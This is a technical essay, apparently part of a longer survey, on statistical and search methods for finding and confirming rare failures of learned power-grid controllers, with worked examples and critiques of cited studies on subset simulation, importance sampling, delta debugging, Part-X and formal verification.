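In one step of the three-line example, a line opens with probability 0.001, and a failure then follows with probability 0.0062. With these two events as the levels, splitting takes about 140,000 runs for the first and 56,000 for the second to reach an overall error of 10 per cent. Plain Monte Carlo would take 16 million runs and importance sampling 670. Splitting needs far more runs than importance sampling because the outage is itself rare and has no intermediate stage at which to split. Splitting also needs randomness after the save point. In a simulator whose cascade follows mechanically from the initial outages, all the copies would end the same way. The saved state must also include the controller's internal state, so splitting can't be used with many sealed modules.

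*Subset simulation* applies a similar idea to the disturbances themselves. Liu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, use this version:

1. Draw 1,000 disturbances from the disturbance model, run them and sort them by score.
2. Keep the worst 100 and set the threshold at the boundary between them and the rest.
3. Extend each of the 100 into a chain of ten. At each link, change the disturbance slightly and accept the change with a probability that depends on how likely the new value is. Return to the old value if the new score is above the threshold.
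4. Sort the resulting 1,000, lower the threshold and repeat until it reaches zero.
5. Multiply 0.1 for each threshold above zero by the fraction of failures in the last batch.

With a line already open in the three-line example, the thresholds would fall at errors of about −1.28 and −2.33, and about 62 per cent of the last batch would fail. The estimate would then be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.62 = 0.0062, which is correct. The method works only with a score that changes gradually, so the load-loss score would not work.

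Liu and colleagues tested subset simulation on a 9-bus grid with three uncertain loads and two uncertain wind speeds. They simulated a short circuit lasting a tenth of a second and counted a failure when the generators fell out of step. They estimated the failure probability 100 times, using about 3,700 simulations each time. The estimates averaged 4.9 in 10,000, close to the 4.8 from a single Monte Carlo run of 100,000 simulations. They varied by 33 per cent across repetitions, against 69 per cent for Monte Carlo sampling with the same number of simulations, and 22 of the 100 Monte Carlo estimates were zero.

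An error of 33 per cent is still large, and Monte Carlo sampling would match it with about 19,000 runs, roughly five times as many as subset simulation needs. This advantage should grow for rarer failures, because each further tenfold drop in probability adds only 900 runs to subset simulation, although its error also grows a little. Subset simulation also produces more unstable cases to study, with an average of 489 per repetition compared with 1.6 for Monte Carlo sampling.

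### Weighted sampling of whole cascades

Sloothaak and colleagues name importance sampling and splitting as the remedies when plain simulation of cascades becomes too slow. In early work, Guo and colleagues used *sequential importance sampling*, which changes the probabilities at each stage of a cascade instead of only at the start. They multiplied each component's outage probability by 1.5 at every stage, up to a cap. A run's weight is the product, over all stages, of the original probability of that stage's outcome divided by its altered probability.

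On a 300-bus test grid with 24,000 megawatts of load, 2,000 weighted runs gave almost the same distribution of load loss as 50,000 ordinary runs for losses up to 1,000 megawatts. The ordinary runs produced no larger losses, while the weighted runs produced losses of up to 1,400 megawatts with an estimated probability of nearly 1 in 100 million.

The agreement below 1,000 megawatts is good evidence, but the last figure is much less trustworthy. Each of the 2,000 runs contributes its weight divided by 2,000, so an estimate of 1 in 100 million implies weights of about 2 in 100,000 or less. With a multiplier of 1.5, a run's weight falls that low only after about 27 outages. A cascade that reached the same loss through ten outages would have a weight nearly a thousand times as large, so a single one in the sample would have raised the estimate by a similar factor.

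Raising the multiplier to 2 let the method reach losses above 2,000 megawatts but made its estimates less accurate than Monte Carlo sampling for losses below 600 megawatts. On a 1,122-bus grid, the method's variance was somewhat higher than Monte Carlo's for losses above 1,000 megawatts and 20 times lower for losses above 3,000. Neither grid had a learned controller. Adding one would not change the formula for the weights, which involves only the outage probabilities, but the controller's actions would change which outages follow and therefore which multiplier works.

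### Faults that overload other lines

Three more recent studies apply the cross-entropy method to a possible first stage of a cascade. After a common type of fault, protection disconnects one of a line's three phases for a fraction of a second and then reconnects it. The generators swing in response, and occasionally the swing overloads another line or transformer for several seconds. The studies add up the overload time across all monitored lines. None simulates the tripping of overloaded lines, so they estimate the probability of a dangerous first stage rather than of a blackout.

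Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies*, began with a 32-bus open model. They report a thousandfold gain in efficiency over direct Monte Carlo sampling. That gain combines three improvements, two of which make each simulation faster, so it is unclear how much the sampling contributed.

The second study, *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026), used the IEEE 118-bus test grid, with 3,000 runs to adapt the proposal and between 2,000 and 12,500 to estimate the probabilities. The estimated probability of more than ten seconds of overload was 0.002121 with the cross-entropy method and 0.002120 with 50,000 Monte Carlo runs. These estimates are suspiciously close, because a Monte Carlo estimate based on about 106 failures should have a standard error of about 10 per cent. The estimates for the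 other three thresholds match just as closely. In a second table, two Monte Carlo estimates are below 1 in 50,000 although they come from 50,000 runs. Almada and colleagues acknowledge that these cannot be simple frequencies. The tables are therefore poor evidence that the method is accurate.

In the same study, the estimated probability depended heavily on the model. Random fluctuations at the ends of the faulted line, which the researchers specified rather than measured, raised the probability of ten seconds of overload from about 2 in a million to 2 in 1,000. No sampling method can compensate for that much uncertainty in the simulator.

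The third study, *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026), addresses this on a reduced 240-bus model of the western North American grid. The researchers fitted the fluctuations and the strength of the faulted line to a much more detailed simulation of 25 faulted lines in 46 operating states each. On 25 other lines, fitting reduced the model's average error in the grid's state from 24 to 40 per cent to about 10 per cent. They then sampled faults on 329 lines. The run counts below include the 5,000 runs used to adapt the proposal.

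| Overload time exceeded | Cross-entropy estimate | Relative standard error | Runs | Monte Carlo estimate | Relative standard error | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.60% | 3.0% | 30,000 | 5.61% | 1.2% | 125,000 |
| 0.5 s | 2.63% | 2.1% | 45,000 | 2.64% | 1.5% | 175,000 |
| 5 s | 0.774% | 3.0% | 110,000 | 0.787% | 2.2% | 250,000 |
| 10 s | 0.272% | 7.1% | 160,000 | 0.290% | 3.4% | 300,000 |

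The cross-entropy runs took between a fifth and a half of the computing time of Monte Carlo sampling, but they were less accurate. For the same number of runs, cross-entropy was more accurate than Monte Carlo at 0.5 and 5 seconds and less accurate at 0 and 10. At 10 seconds, where failures were rarest, it would have needed nearly 700,000 runs to match the Monte Carlo error. The reported variance implies that the failures had an average weight of about 2, so the adapted proposal tended to draw them less often than the original distribution would have. This is probably because the adaptation favoured the largest overload totals, without using weights or the threshold, instead of following step 3 of the method.

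The comparison with the detailed simulation covers the grid's state at one moment but, as Almada and colleagues point out, not the overload times or their probabilities. A small error near the threshold can greatly change the estimated probability of a rare event. Rerunning 300 of the failing and nearly failing cases in the detailed simulation, for ten simulated seconds each, would check this directly. At the published speed of 29 seconds of computing per simulated second, that would take about a day on one processor core.

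### Recognising a bad estimate

The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted failures that would give the same accuracy. For the failing runs it is

(Σ I·w)² / Σ (I·w)².

In the one-step example, 670 runs contain about 170 failures with an effective sample size of about 87. The relative error is therefore about 1/√87, close to the intended 10 per cent. If the effective sample size is below ten or so, the estimate gives little more than the order of magnitude.

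Some studies compute this figure over all runs, including safe ones. A high value then shows only that the proposal stays close to the disturbance model, and Monte Carlo sampling scores 100 per cent by definition. In the 240-bus study the figure was about 124,500 out of 155,000 at the ten-second threshold, yet the estimate was worse than Monte Carlo sampling would have given with as many runs.

The largest weight's share of the total is just as easy to compute. In the example with two flaws, the lucky run with a weight of 6.8 would make up more than 99.9 per cent of the estimate. That run is a real failure in a region that the proposal neglects, so the tester should not dismiss it as an outlier. The tester should add a component there and start again with a fresh batch.

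Neither number reveals a region that no run has reached. With the second flaw undiscovered, the effective size is still about 87 and no weight is unusually large. Restarting the whole procedure from different proposals can expose a missed region. A restart that settles on the first flaw would give an estimate of about 6 in a million, and one that settles on the second about 23 in a million, each with a small error. The estimates differ by far more than those errors can explain, and here the true probability is their sum. Agreement between restarts is weaker evidence that nothing was missed, because they may all miss the same region.

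The tester can also check the estimate without using more simulator time, by computing the weight p(x)/q(x) for every failure that adaptive stress testing, Bayesian optimization or a trained adversary has already found. Under the proposal centred at −2.5, a known failure at +2 would have a weight about a million times the estimated failure probability, which is enough to reject the estimate.

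## Checking whether the controller caused the cascade

A search may leave the tester with hundreds of recorded failures. Some come from faults in the simulator, many repeat one another, and in others the grid would have collapsed under any controller. The tester can sort them in six steps:

1. Replay each failure to see whether it recurs.
2. Run it in another simulator, or at least with another solver, to rule out a simulator fault.
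3. Remove the disturbances that the failure doesn't need.
4. Group the shortened failures by how they unfold.
5. Rerun a few from each group in a more detailed simulator.
6. Run the same disturbances with a baseline controller (a simpler or older one) and with no controller at all.

### Replaying the failure

Even with every seed and disturbance stored, a replay can differ from the original run because of rounding, message delays or the order in which programs run. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) cites a study of driving simulators in which up to 74 per cent of the tests in some configurations were *flaky*, meaning that identical runs gave different results. In such a simulator, a single replay is weak evidence. Even if a failure never recurs in 30 replays, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it occurs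 in fewer than about 10 per cent of runs.

A failure that recurs every time may still be caused by the simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three lane-keeping systems for cars and counted a failure as valid only if it occurred in three different simulators. When the search used one simulator, 47 per cent of the failures it found were valid. When it ran every test in two simulators and favoured tests on which they agreed, 70 per cent were valid.

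Those systems steer by camera images, which each simulator renders differently, so the share of false failures may be much lower for power flows. Agreement between grid simulators can also mislead, because two solvers that both compute steady flows leave out the same oscillations and faulty relays, and so can agree on a cascade that would not happen on a real grid.

### Shortening it

*Delta debugging*, which Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced for software, shortens a failure automatically:

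1. Split the list of disturbances into parts.
2. Run each part alone, then run the list without that part.
3. If any shorter list still causes the failure, keep it and start again from there.
4. If none does, split the list into smaller parts.
5. Stop when removing any single disturbance makes the failure disappear.

In the three-line example, a failure found by random draws has eleven parts: one line opening and ten measurement errors. Delta debugging, which here removes an error by setting it to zero, would remove nine errors and leave the line opening and the measurement error from the same step. The tester could then shrink that error until the failure disappears, just short of −2.5 standard deviations. To change errors individually, the tester needs the disturbances themselves, because a seed fixes everything in a step at once.

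Delta debugging does not always find a minimal trigger. Suppose that losing lines A and C causes a cascade because the controller stays idle. If the grid also loses either B or D, a flow passes the controller's activation threshold and the controller saves the grid. If it loses all four lines, the controller's action is not enough to prevent a cascade. No other combination causes one. Starting from all four lines, delta debugging tests the halves A–B and C–D, then each line alone and each set of three. None of these causes a cascade, so it stops with all four lines and never tries A and C. For a list of five disturbances, the tester can make sure that no smaller trigger was missed by running all 30 smaller combinations.

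Flaky simulators can give different results for the same test, which makes each decision in the procedure uncertain, so Valle and colleagues ran every candidate 30 times. They checked whether the failure recurred about as often as before and still looked like the same failure. They tested the method on a small robot and on software that assigns lifts to passengers. One lift test covered a full day and took about six minutes to simulate, so 30 runs would take about three hours. A faster version ran each candidate once, repeated it immediately only if the failure did not appear, and left the other checks until later.

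In all six lift tests, the shortened failures recurred more often than the originals. Valle and colleagues attribute this to the removal of events that had been adding random variation. The method keeps only the most frequent kind of failure, on the assumption that it is the most critical. That is a poor assumption for blackouts, because a rarer kind of failure may be far larger. A grid tester should therefore shorten each kind separately.

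### Grouping, and a closer simulation

Grouping failures works better after shortening them, since irrelevant disturbances can make two copies of one failure look different. Useful features include the first line to trip, the controller's last action before that and the share of load lost. Automatic methods can replace the manual sorting that Lee and colleagues did, but they can split one defect's failures into several groups. For the robot's failures, Valle and colleagues found that the common k-means algorithm produced three groups from positions that varied by only about five centimetres, while another method produced one.

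The tester needs less detailed simulation if they run only a few cascades from each group. The detailed model of the western North American grid that Almada and colleagues used takes 29 seconds of computing per simulated second. Simulating one minute of each of 500 cascades would take ten days on one processor core, but simulating two cascades from each of twelve groups would take about half a day.

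If even that is too slow, *paired-system evaluation* can help choose the cases. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* estimates how severe a scenario x would be in the detailed system with

μ(x) = average(ŷ − β·y) + β·average(y).

Here y is the severity in the fast simulator, and ŷ is the severity that a model fitted to the detailed runs so far predicts for the detailed simulator. The first average covers a few scenarios close to x that have both values, and the second covers further nearby scenarios run only in the fast simulator. β reflects how closely the two severities vary together and is zero if they are unrelated.

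Suppose that, for the few scenarios, the predicted loss of load is 12 per cent and the fast simulator gives 30 per cent. For the further scenarios the fast simulator gives 40 per cent, and β is 0.5. The estimate is then 12 − 15 + 20 = 17 per cent. The fast simulator's figures are far too high, but they still show that losses are worse in the surrounding region than in the few scenarios. Some detailed runs should also test cases where the fast simulator found no failure, because it can miss failures as well as report false ones.

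### The same disturbances with another controller

Once a failure has survived these checks, the comparison runs show what part the controller played.

| Learned controller | Baseline controller | No controller | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Cascade | Cascade | The grid could not withstand these disturbances |
| Cascade | Survives | Cascade | The learned controller missed a rescue that was available |
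| Cascade | Survives | Survives | The learned controller's own actions caused the cascade |
| Cascade | Cascade | Survives | Both controllers acted harmfully |

Cascades in the first row belong to the grid, though a better controller than either of these might still have prevented some of them.

In the three-line example, suppose the baseline controller cuts 60 megawatts of load whenever a breaker opens, regardless of the flow reading. The tester replays the failure, in which a line opens and the flow reading has an error of −2.5 standard deviations. The remaining lines trip both with no controller and with the learned controller. With the baseline, each remaining line carries 90 megawatts and stays in service. This is the case in the second row, and the learned controller is at fault because it relies on one flow reading.

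The learned controller may be better than the baseline. Without any controller, every line opening would black out the system, and the learned controller prevents 99.4 per cent of those blackouts. The baseline would fail more often than the learned controller if the breaker's signal went missing in more than 0.62 per cent of openings. The replay cannot show which controller fails more often, because all of its disturbances come from a search aimed at the learned controller.

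The replay must also repeat the same outages. Grid2Op's opponent favours heavily loaded lines, so if the baseline controller loads the lines differently, the opponent may cut a different one, making the comparison unfair.

The tester can find the decision that mattered by handing control to the baseline at earlier and earlier steps until the grid survives. That decision may come long before the first overload. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that is already going too fast to avoid a later collision by braking.

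### Differential adaptive stress testing

Replaying failures on a baseline wastes effort if the grid caused most of them. *Differential adaptive stress testing* (DAST), also from Lee and colleagues, builds the comparison into the search. It runs two simulators side by side, identical except that one contains the system under test and the other the baseline. The adversary picks one seed at each step, and both simulators use it. When both runs end, the adversary receives a reward that depends on both outcomes. In the table, R_E is the bonus for a failure, and d₁ and d₂ are the miss distances in the first and second simulators.

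| System under test | Baseline | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Survives | R_E + d₂ |
| Fails | Fails | 0 |
| Survives | Survives | d₂ − d₁ |
| Survives | Fails | −R_E − d₁ |

The search gets no reward for a disturbance that makes both the system under test and the baseline fail. When both survive, the reward rises as the system under test gets closer to failure and the baseline stays further from it, which guides the search.

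The adversary's reward also includes the log-probabilities of the disturbances in both simulators, so each disturbance counts twice while the two runs match. In the three-line example, the log-probability of the best failure path is 10 lower than that of the quiet run, so the other reward terms must now make up a difference of 20 instead of 10.

Using the same seed for both controllers does not guarantee the same disturbances, because the simulator draws them from p(x | s), and the state s differs once the controllers have acted differently. If one system tells a pilot to climb and the other does not, the aircraft are soon in different positions, and the same seed can produce different turns. The same would happen on a grid wherever outage rates depend on line loading. A difference in outcome may then be partly due to chance. The tester can check by restarting both simulators from the moment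 they diverged, with a few hundred fresh seeds each, and comparing how often each one fails. The three-line example does not have this problem, because its outages and errors do not depend on the state.

Lee and colleagues used DAST to look for encounters in which ACAS X fails but TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace, does not. They searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters with 3,000 iterations each and kept the ten best paths from each, 27,000 in total. Only 28 of these contained a near-collision, and they came from 10 starting points. A search for encounters in which TCAS fails but ACAS X does not found 39 near-collisions from 22 starting points.

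Counting starting points is fairer than counting paths, because several paths from one start may be variants of the same encounter. If both systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about one time in 20, so the result is modest evidence for ACAS X. Much larger random samples also favour ACAS X. In three sets of simulated encounters, the largest with 75 million, it had 17 to 54 per cent fewer near-collisions than TCAS.

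A designer can learn more from the individual failures than from the totals. In one, two aircraft were climbing and descending towards each other at more than 70 feet per second. In the run with TCAS, it gave no instruction and they passed safely. In the run with ACAS X, it told both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before the instruction could take effect. ACAS X then strengthened its instructions in the same directions, which brought the aircraft back together. Because TCAS never intervened, its run also serves as a run with no controller, so the case belongs in the third row of the earlier table, unless the drift between the simulators contributed.

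In another failure, TCAS prevented the near-collision by warning the pilots earlier. ACAS X tends to warn later, which helps it issue less than half as many alerts, so this weakness comes from a deliberate trade-off. In a third failure, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether aircraft would ever reach the encounter's starting positions. Grid testers who start searches from saved states should check that the controller could have brought the grid into those states.

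### What a repair costs

Knowing the cause helps developers choose a repair. In the three-line example, they could lower the threshold for cutting load from 100 megawatts to 90. Failure would then require an error of −3.75 standard deviations, and the probability of failure per step would fall from 6.2 in a million to about 9 in 100 million. But if the controller also reads the normal flow of 80 megawatts with the same random error, it would cut load needlessly in 10.6 per cent of steps, up from 0.6 per cent. The controller would avoid most of these needless cuts if it also used the breaker signal.

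Retraining on the failures found can have a similar side effect. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, trained ship controllers to reach a goal while obeying the collision rules at sea. In each training round, an optimiser looked for movements of a second ship that would make the current controller break the rules. The resulting scenarios went into a training pool of 1,024. The table compares controllers trained this way, using three different optimisers, with controllers trained on random scenarios. Rule-keeping is measured only over encounters in which a rule applied.

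| | Trained on random scenarios | Trained on found failures |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the rules, random scenarios | 78.3% | 89–90% |
| Kept the rules, scenarios from the search | 35.9% | 72–73% |
| Reached the goal, random scenarios | 75.1% | 44–47% |

The retrained controllers made wider evasive turns and reached their goals much less often. A grid controller retrained on blackouts could learn to cut load or call on expensive generators at the first sign of trouble. The 72–73 per cent figure is also optimistic, because the test scenarios came from the pools these controllers had trained on, and they still broke the rules in more than a quarter of those encounters.

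Retraining can also introduce new failures because it changes the whole network. Kresse and colleagues avoid this with controllers that divide the possible states into cells and take one fixed action in each. Their method computes a region that contains every state the system could reach, traces each possible violation back to an earlier decision, and changes the action only in the cells involved. On a cruise-control task, it repaired all five trained controllers and proved that none would hit the car in front. Another 200,000 steps of training gave unstable results, and none of the retrained controllers was safe in every test.

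On a car-navigation task, a controller had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but the method could not prove it safe without changing 39 cells. The controller may have had a rare flaw in those cells, or the calculation may have been too cautious, because it overestimates which states are reachable. The method has so far worked only on systems with a handful of variables, whereas a grid controller reads hundreds of flows.

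### Searching again with a fresh adversary

After a repair, the tester should replay the old failures, but passing them is weak evidence because the repair targeted them. In the three-line example with the lower threshold, every old failure with an error between −2.5 and −3.75 standard deviations would now pass, while larger negative errors would still cause a blackout.

The drop from 68 to 19 per cent in the ship experiments showed that an adversary trained against the old controller is just as limited. *ROAM* (2026) tested learned controllers that defend a grid against falsified measurements. One measure of the defence was 2.6 times worse against a trained attacker than in standard tests on a 14-bus grid, and 1.9 times worse on a 57-bus grid.

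Adversaries can also lose skills over successive rounds of training. In two of the three training schemes that Quick and colleagues tried on wind farms, later adversaries confused a fixed expert controller less than the first adversary had. Testers should therefore start the new adversary from random weights instead of continuing to train an old one.

A differential search with the repaired controller as the system under test and the old version as the baseline looks directly for failures that the repair introduced. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes a check that takes less compute. It runs the same inputs through successive versions and flags any difference in behaviour. This works well for common changes but, like random sampling, can miss new failures that are rare.

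### Why trigger lists stay restricted

Reducing a failure path to its minimal trigger makes the weakness easier to fix but also easier to exploit. A raw path may include dozens of outages, most of them irrelevant, while a minimal trigger includes only those needed to cause the failure. Someone with a list like the Polish model's 540 pairs, but for a real grid, would know which lines to attack without using a simulator, and the operator could not remove the weaknesses quickly because new lines take years to build.

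For that reason, trigger lists for real grids should go only to the people who plan, run and protect those grids. Researchers can publish their methods and their results on test systems. Developers can also publish the cause of a failure, such as a controller's reliance on a single flow reading, without naming the line.

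## What a search that finds nothing shows

After a repair, a fresh adversary may search for days without finding a failure. There are three possible explanations: no failure exists, the search missed one, or the set-up excluded it. The three-line example can produce each of them:

- *No failure exists.* The controller cuts load whenever a breaker opens, whatever its flow reading, and the breaker's signal never fails.
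- *The search missed it.* The controller relies on its flow reading, but no run combined an open line with an error of −2.5 standard deviations or lower.
- *The set-up excluded it.* The tester limited measurement errors to two standard deviations, so no run could contain the error that causes the failure.

The search logs look much the same in all three cases. Lee and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about the 82 ACAS X encounters in which their search found no near-collision. The search probably missed near-collisions in some of them, since longer searches found near-collisions in more encounters.

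### Convergence in the limit

Many search algorithms have a proof that they will eventually find the best answer. Lee and colleagues cite such a proof for their version of tree search, which approaches the optimal path as the number of iterations grows without limit. Random sampling has a similar property. If a run fails with probability p, the chance that N runs all miss the failure is (1−p)^N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows, for any p above zero. After 2,000 runs, the chance of having missed the failure is 88 per cent in the three-line example, and 99.9998 per cent for a failure with a probability of one in a billion. The guarantee holds in both cases, so a tester can't use it to judge whether 2,000 runs were enough.

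Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, measured how often a finite search misses a failure on the F-16 ground-collision benchmark, in which the search chooses three starting angles. They repeated their search 50 times at each starting altitude, with at most 5,000 runs per search.

| Starting altitude (feet) | Searches that found a crash, out of 50 | Lowest point in any run (feet) | Estimated share of starting angles that crash |
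|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | −38.5 | 687 in a million |
| 2,338.0 | 35 | −0.45 | 4.9 in a million |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | −0.04 | 3.3 in a million |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 3.1 in a million |
| 2,350 | 0 | 11.6 | 0.004 in a million |

At 2,338.4 feet, the aircraft can crash, but a single search had a 92 per cent chance of finding no crash. A 95 per cent chance of finding one would take about 36 searches. Random sampling found none there in 250,000 runs.

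The lowest altitude reached in any run is more informative than the absence of a crash. It rises by almost exactly one foot for every extra foot of starting altitude. If a crash were possible from 2,350 feet, the search must have missed a run more than 11 feet lower than any it found, which is hard to believe. From 2,338.5 feet, it need only have missed a run 0.06 feet lower, so finding no crash doesn't settle whether one is possible. This reasoning requires a score that changes smoothly, which may not be the case for a grid controller that switches lines.

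### What random runs without failures support

If N independent random runs produce no failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that p, the probability of failure in a single run, is below 3/N. This bound comes from setting (1−p)^N, the probability of no failures in N runs, equal to 5 per cent and solving for p, which gives approximately −ln(0.05)/N. The 95 per cent describes the method, because a controller whose failure probability is 3/N or more would get through N runs without failing at most 5 per cent of the time.

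In the three-line example, 10,000 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the probability of failure in a ten-step run. The true probability is 0.62 in 10,000, so the bound is correct. However, the faulty controller has a 54 per cent chance of completing all 10,000 runs without a failure.

Corso and colleagues give a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, under which the probability that p is p₀ or more is at most 2·e^(−2N·p₀²). For 10,000 clean runs it limits p only to 1.4 per cent, about 45 times weaker than 3/N, because it ignores how little the number of failures varies when failures are rare. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 18 billion runs with this bound, compared with 300,000 under the 3/N rule.

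They also describe a Bayesian version, which starts from a prior belief about p and updates it after every run. Suppose the developers count an older controller's record as 90,000 clean runs. Ten thousand clean runs of the new controller then give a bound of about 3 in 100,000. The true failure probability in the three-line example is twice that, so the bound is wrong, and nine-tenths of the runs behind it came from the prior.

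The 3/N rule also assumes a single attempt. Suppose developers retrain the controller after every batch that contains a failure, and each new version still fails with probability 3/N. Each batch has a 5 per cent chance of containing no failures, so ten attempts have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one such batch.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, apply similar reasoning to neural-network controllers for a pole balanced on a cart and for a quadrotor drone. They draw starting states evenly from a chosen region and disturbances from a chosen random process. If enough runs finish without a violation, the probability of a violation is at most ε with confidence 1−δ. For ε = 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, about 300 runs are enough. If a run does produce a violation, they add that case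 to the training set, retrain the controller and test again. The certificate applies only to the region, random process and run length used in the test.

### Why a search's own runs do not support the bound

The 3/N rule needs runs drawn independently from the disturbance model, whereas a search chooses each run based on earlier ones. For example, an adversary may settle on cutting the same power line in all 10,000 runs. If the controller handles that outage, the runs repeat a single test, and 3/N would be far too optimistic. A good search visits dangerous cases more often than chance would, so finding no failures can be stronger evidence than the same number of random runs without a failure. The tester can't tell how much stronger without further information.

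A tester can bound the failure probability by fixing a proposal distribution in advance and using importance sampling weights. If no failure can have a weight above w_max, then N clean runs from the proposal bound the probability at w_max · 3/N. In one step of the three-line example, the proposal could open a line half the time instead of once in 1,000 steps. A failure that needs an open line then has a weight of 0.002, so 10,000 clean runs would bound the failure probability at 6 in 10 million, 500 times tighter than random runs would. The faulty controller would not get this bound, because it would fail about 31 times in 10,000 runs. If the tester can't rule out failures with all three lines in service, the largest possible weight is 2, and the bound is twice as large as the one from random runs.

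If the search is adaptive, the tester can measure how often it finds a flaw planted on purpose. If 20 separate searches with fresh seeds and the usual budget all find the flaw, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a search missing it is below 14 per cent. This figure applies only to flaws about as hard to find as the planted one.

Corso and colleagues describe *coverage* measures as another way to decide when to stop. One, based on *dispersion*, averages the distance from each point on a grid of possible disturbances to the nearest run. A score of 1 means there is a run at every grid point. The measure needs no disturbance model, but it does not account for failures between the grid points. Suppose a tester tries the measurement error at every half standard deviation from −4 to 4, which scores 1 on that grid. A controller that failed only for errors between 1.1 and 1.4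 would pass every test, although 5.5 per cent of errors fall in that band.

### Falsification with probabilistic guarantees

Some tools try to attach a guarantee to the search itself. In the 2026 ARCH contest, Khandait and colleagues report that Part-X was the only one to do so. It works as follows:

1. Divide the range of inputs into boxes, make some runs in each and fit a separate Gaussian process to each box.
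2. Label a box safe if the model predicts positive scores throughout, even after allowing for its uncertainty, and failing if it predicts negative scores throughout.
3. Cut every undecided box in two and repeat. Keep making some runs in the labelled boxes, and withdraw a label if the updated model no longer supports it.
4. Stop when the runs are used up or the remaining boxes reach a minimum size, then estimate the share of the input range that fails.

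The guarantee is a lower limit on the probability that the wrongly labelled part of the range is smaller than a chosen tolerance. Pedrielli and colleagues prove it for a simulator that always gives the same output for the same input, and for a score that is smooth within each of several regions. They also assume that the settings of the Gaussian process are known and that the first runs in each box produce a model that passes a cross-validation check. A tester can't confirm the smoothness of a sealed controller's score.

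The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of boxes grows. Each safe or failing box contributes a factor of 1 − δ, where

δ = (ln(1/P) + ln(1/α) + 2·ln n + 1)/n.

Here n is the number of runs in the box, α is a chosen error level, and P is a probability that the model assigns to the box. With 100 runs and α = 0.05, δ is at least 0.13. Twenty such boxes use 2,000 runs, the budget Part-X had in the contest, and the product of their factors is at most 0.06. That product is the theorem's lower bound on the probability that the labels are right, within the tolerance. More parameters make this worse. Halving the range of each of the car benchmark's 14 parameters once gives 16,384 boxes, which would need about 330,000 runs at the contest's minimum of 20 runs per box. It is also doubtful that the formula for δ applies at all, because it comes from learning theory, where samples are independent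 draws, and Part-X places many of its runs by Bayesian optimization.

In practice, Part-X gives 95 per cent confidence bounds on the share of inputs that fail, rather than the theorem's probability. Khandait and colleagues print these bounds in a table that uses the fixed input rules, but don't analyse them in depth. Several of the bounds conflict with other results from the same contest.

| Requirement | Part-X trials that found a failure | Part-X bounds on the failing share | Other evidence |
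|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | Random sampling found failures after 74 runs on average |
| All gaps in a line of five cars stay above 7.5 | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | Random sampling succeeded in 6 of 10 trials |
| Gap between the last two cars keeps returning to 8 or more | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | CRLFal and ForeSee each succeeded in 8 of 10 trials |
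| Condenser pressure stays in its band | 0 of 10 | 0 to 2.7 in 100,000 | FReaK succeeded in all 10 trials in 2025 |

The upper bounds of zero are wrong. For the gear requirement, random sampling implies that more than 1 per cent of inputs fail. Part-X itself found violations of both that requirement and the one on all the gaps in every trial. The gear score jumps between levels, which may have made the model inaccurate, and an estimate of volume could also miss a very small failing region. The condenser bound may be correct, because failures can be easy for a different tool to find even if they occupy less than 2.7 in 100,000 of the input range.

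For the F-16, the number of successful searches fell from four to zero between 2,338.4 and 2,338.5 feet, but the estimated failing share barely changed, so the estimate there mostly reflects the model's uncertainty. The confidence intervals come from the spread between repeated searches, so they can't account for a region that every search missed.

Even a correct bound on the share of inputs that fail is not a failure probability, because it treats every input in the range as equally likely. A controller that fails on 1 per cent of the range will fail often if that 1 per cent covers everyday demand, but may never fail in service if it covers only a combination of extremes.

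### Formal verification

A formal proof covers every case in a stated set, so it can't miss a rare one. For a neural-network controller, the usual method is to calculate the reachable states, as Kresse and colleagues did in their repairs. The calculated region is larger than the true one, so if it overlaps the unsafe states, the result is inconclusive.

The ARCH contest has a separate category for proofs about systems with neural network controllers, in which five tools worked on 12 benchmarks in 2025. On two benchmarks, the pendulum and the attitude control of a rotating body, one tool's results differed from the others' because it represented the problem differently. The proofs cover a few seconds of motion in systems such as the pendulum, with two state variables, or a quadrotor, with about a dozen. Most of the networks have a few hundred neurons or fewer. By comparison, a 14-bus grid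 has 20 line flows as well as voltages, generators and substation layouts, and switching a line changes the equations.

Lee and colleagues make a similar point about aircraft collision avoidance. Formal methods can prove that no failures exist, but researchers who applied them usually had to simplify the model or verify only part of the system.

Curcio and colleagues compared statistical testing with mathematical certification. The region they verified statistically was 6 times as large as the certified one for the pole on a cart, and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. The certificate covers every starting state in its region, under its model's assumptions, while the statistical result allows a violation with probability up to ε. Much of the gap may also come from the certification method being conservative, rather than from the controllers.

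A proof also depends on its assumptions. In the three-line example with one line open, a tester who assumes that errors never exceed two standard deviations can prove the controller safe, because the reading is then at least 120 − 16 = 104 megawatts and the controller always cuts load. The proof is valid, but the controller still fails when the error is −2.5 standard deviations, which the assumption excludes.

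### What none of these methods covers

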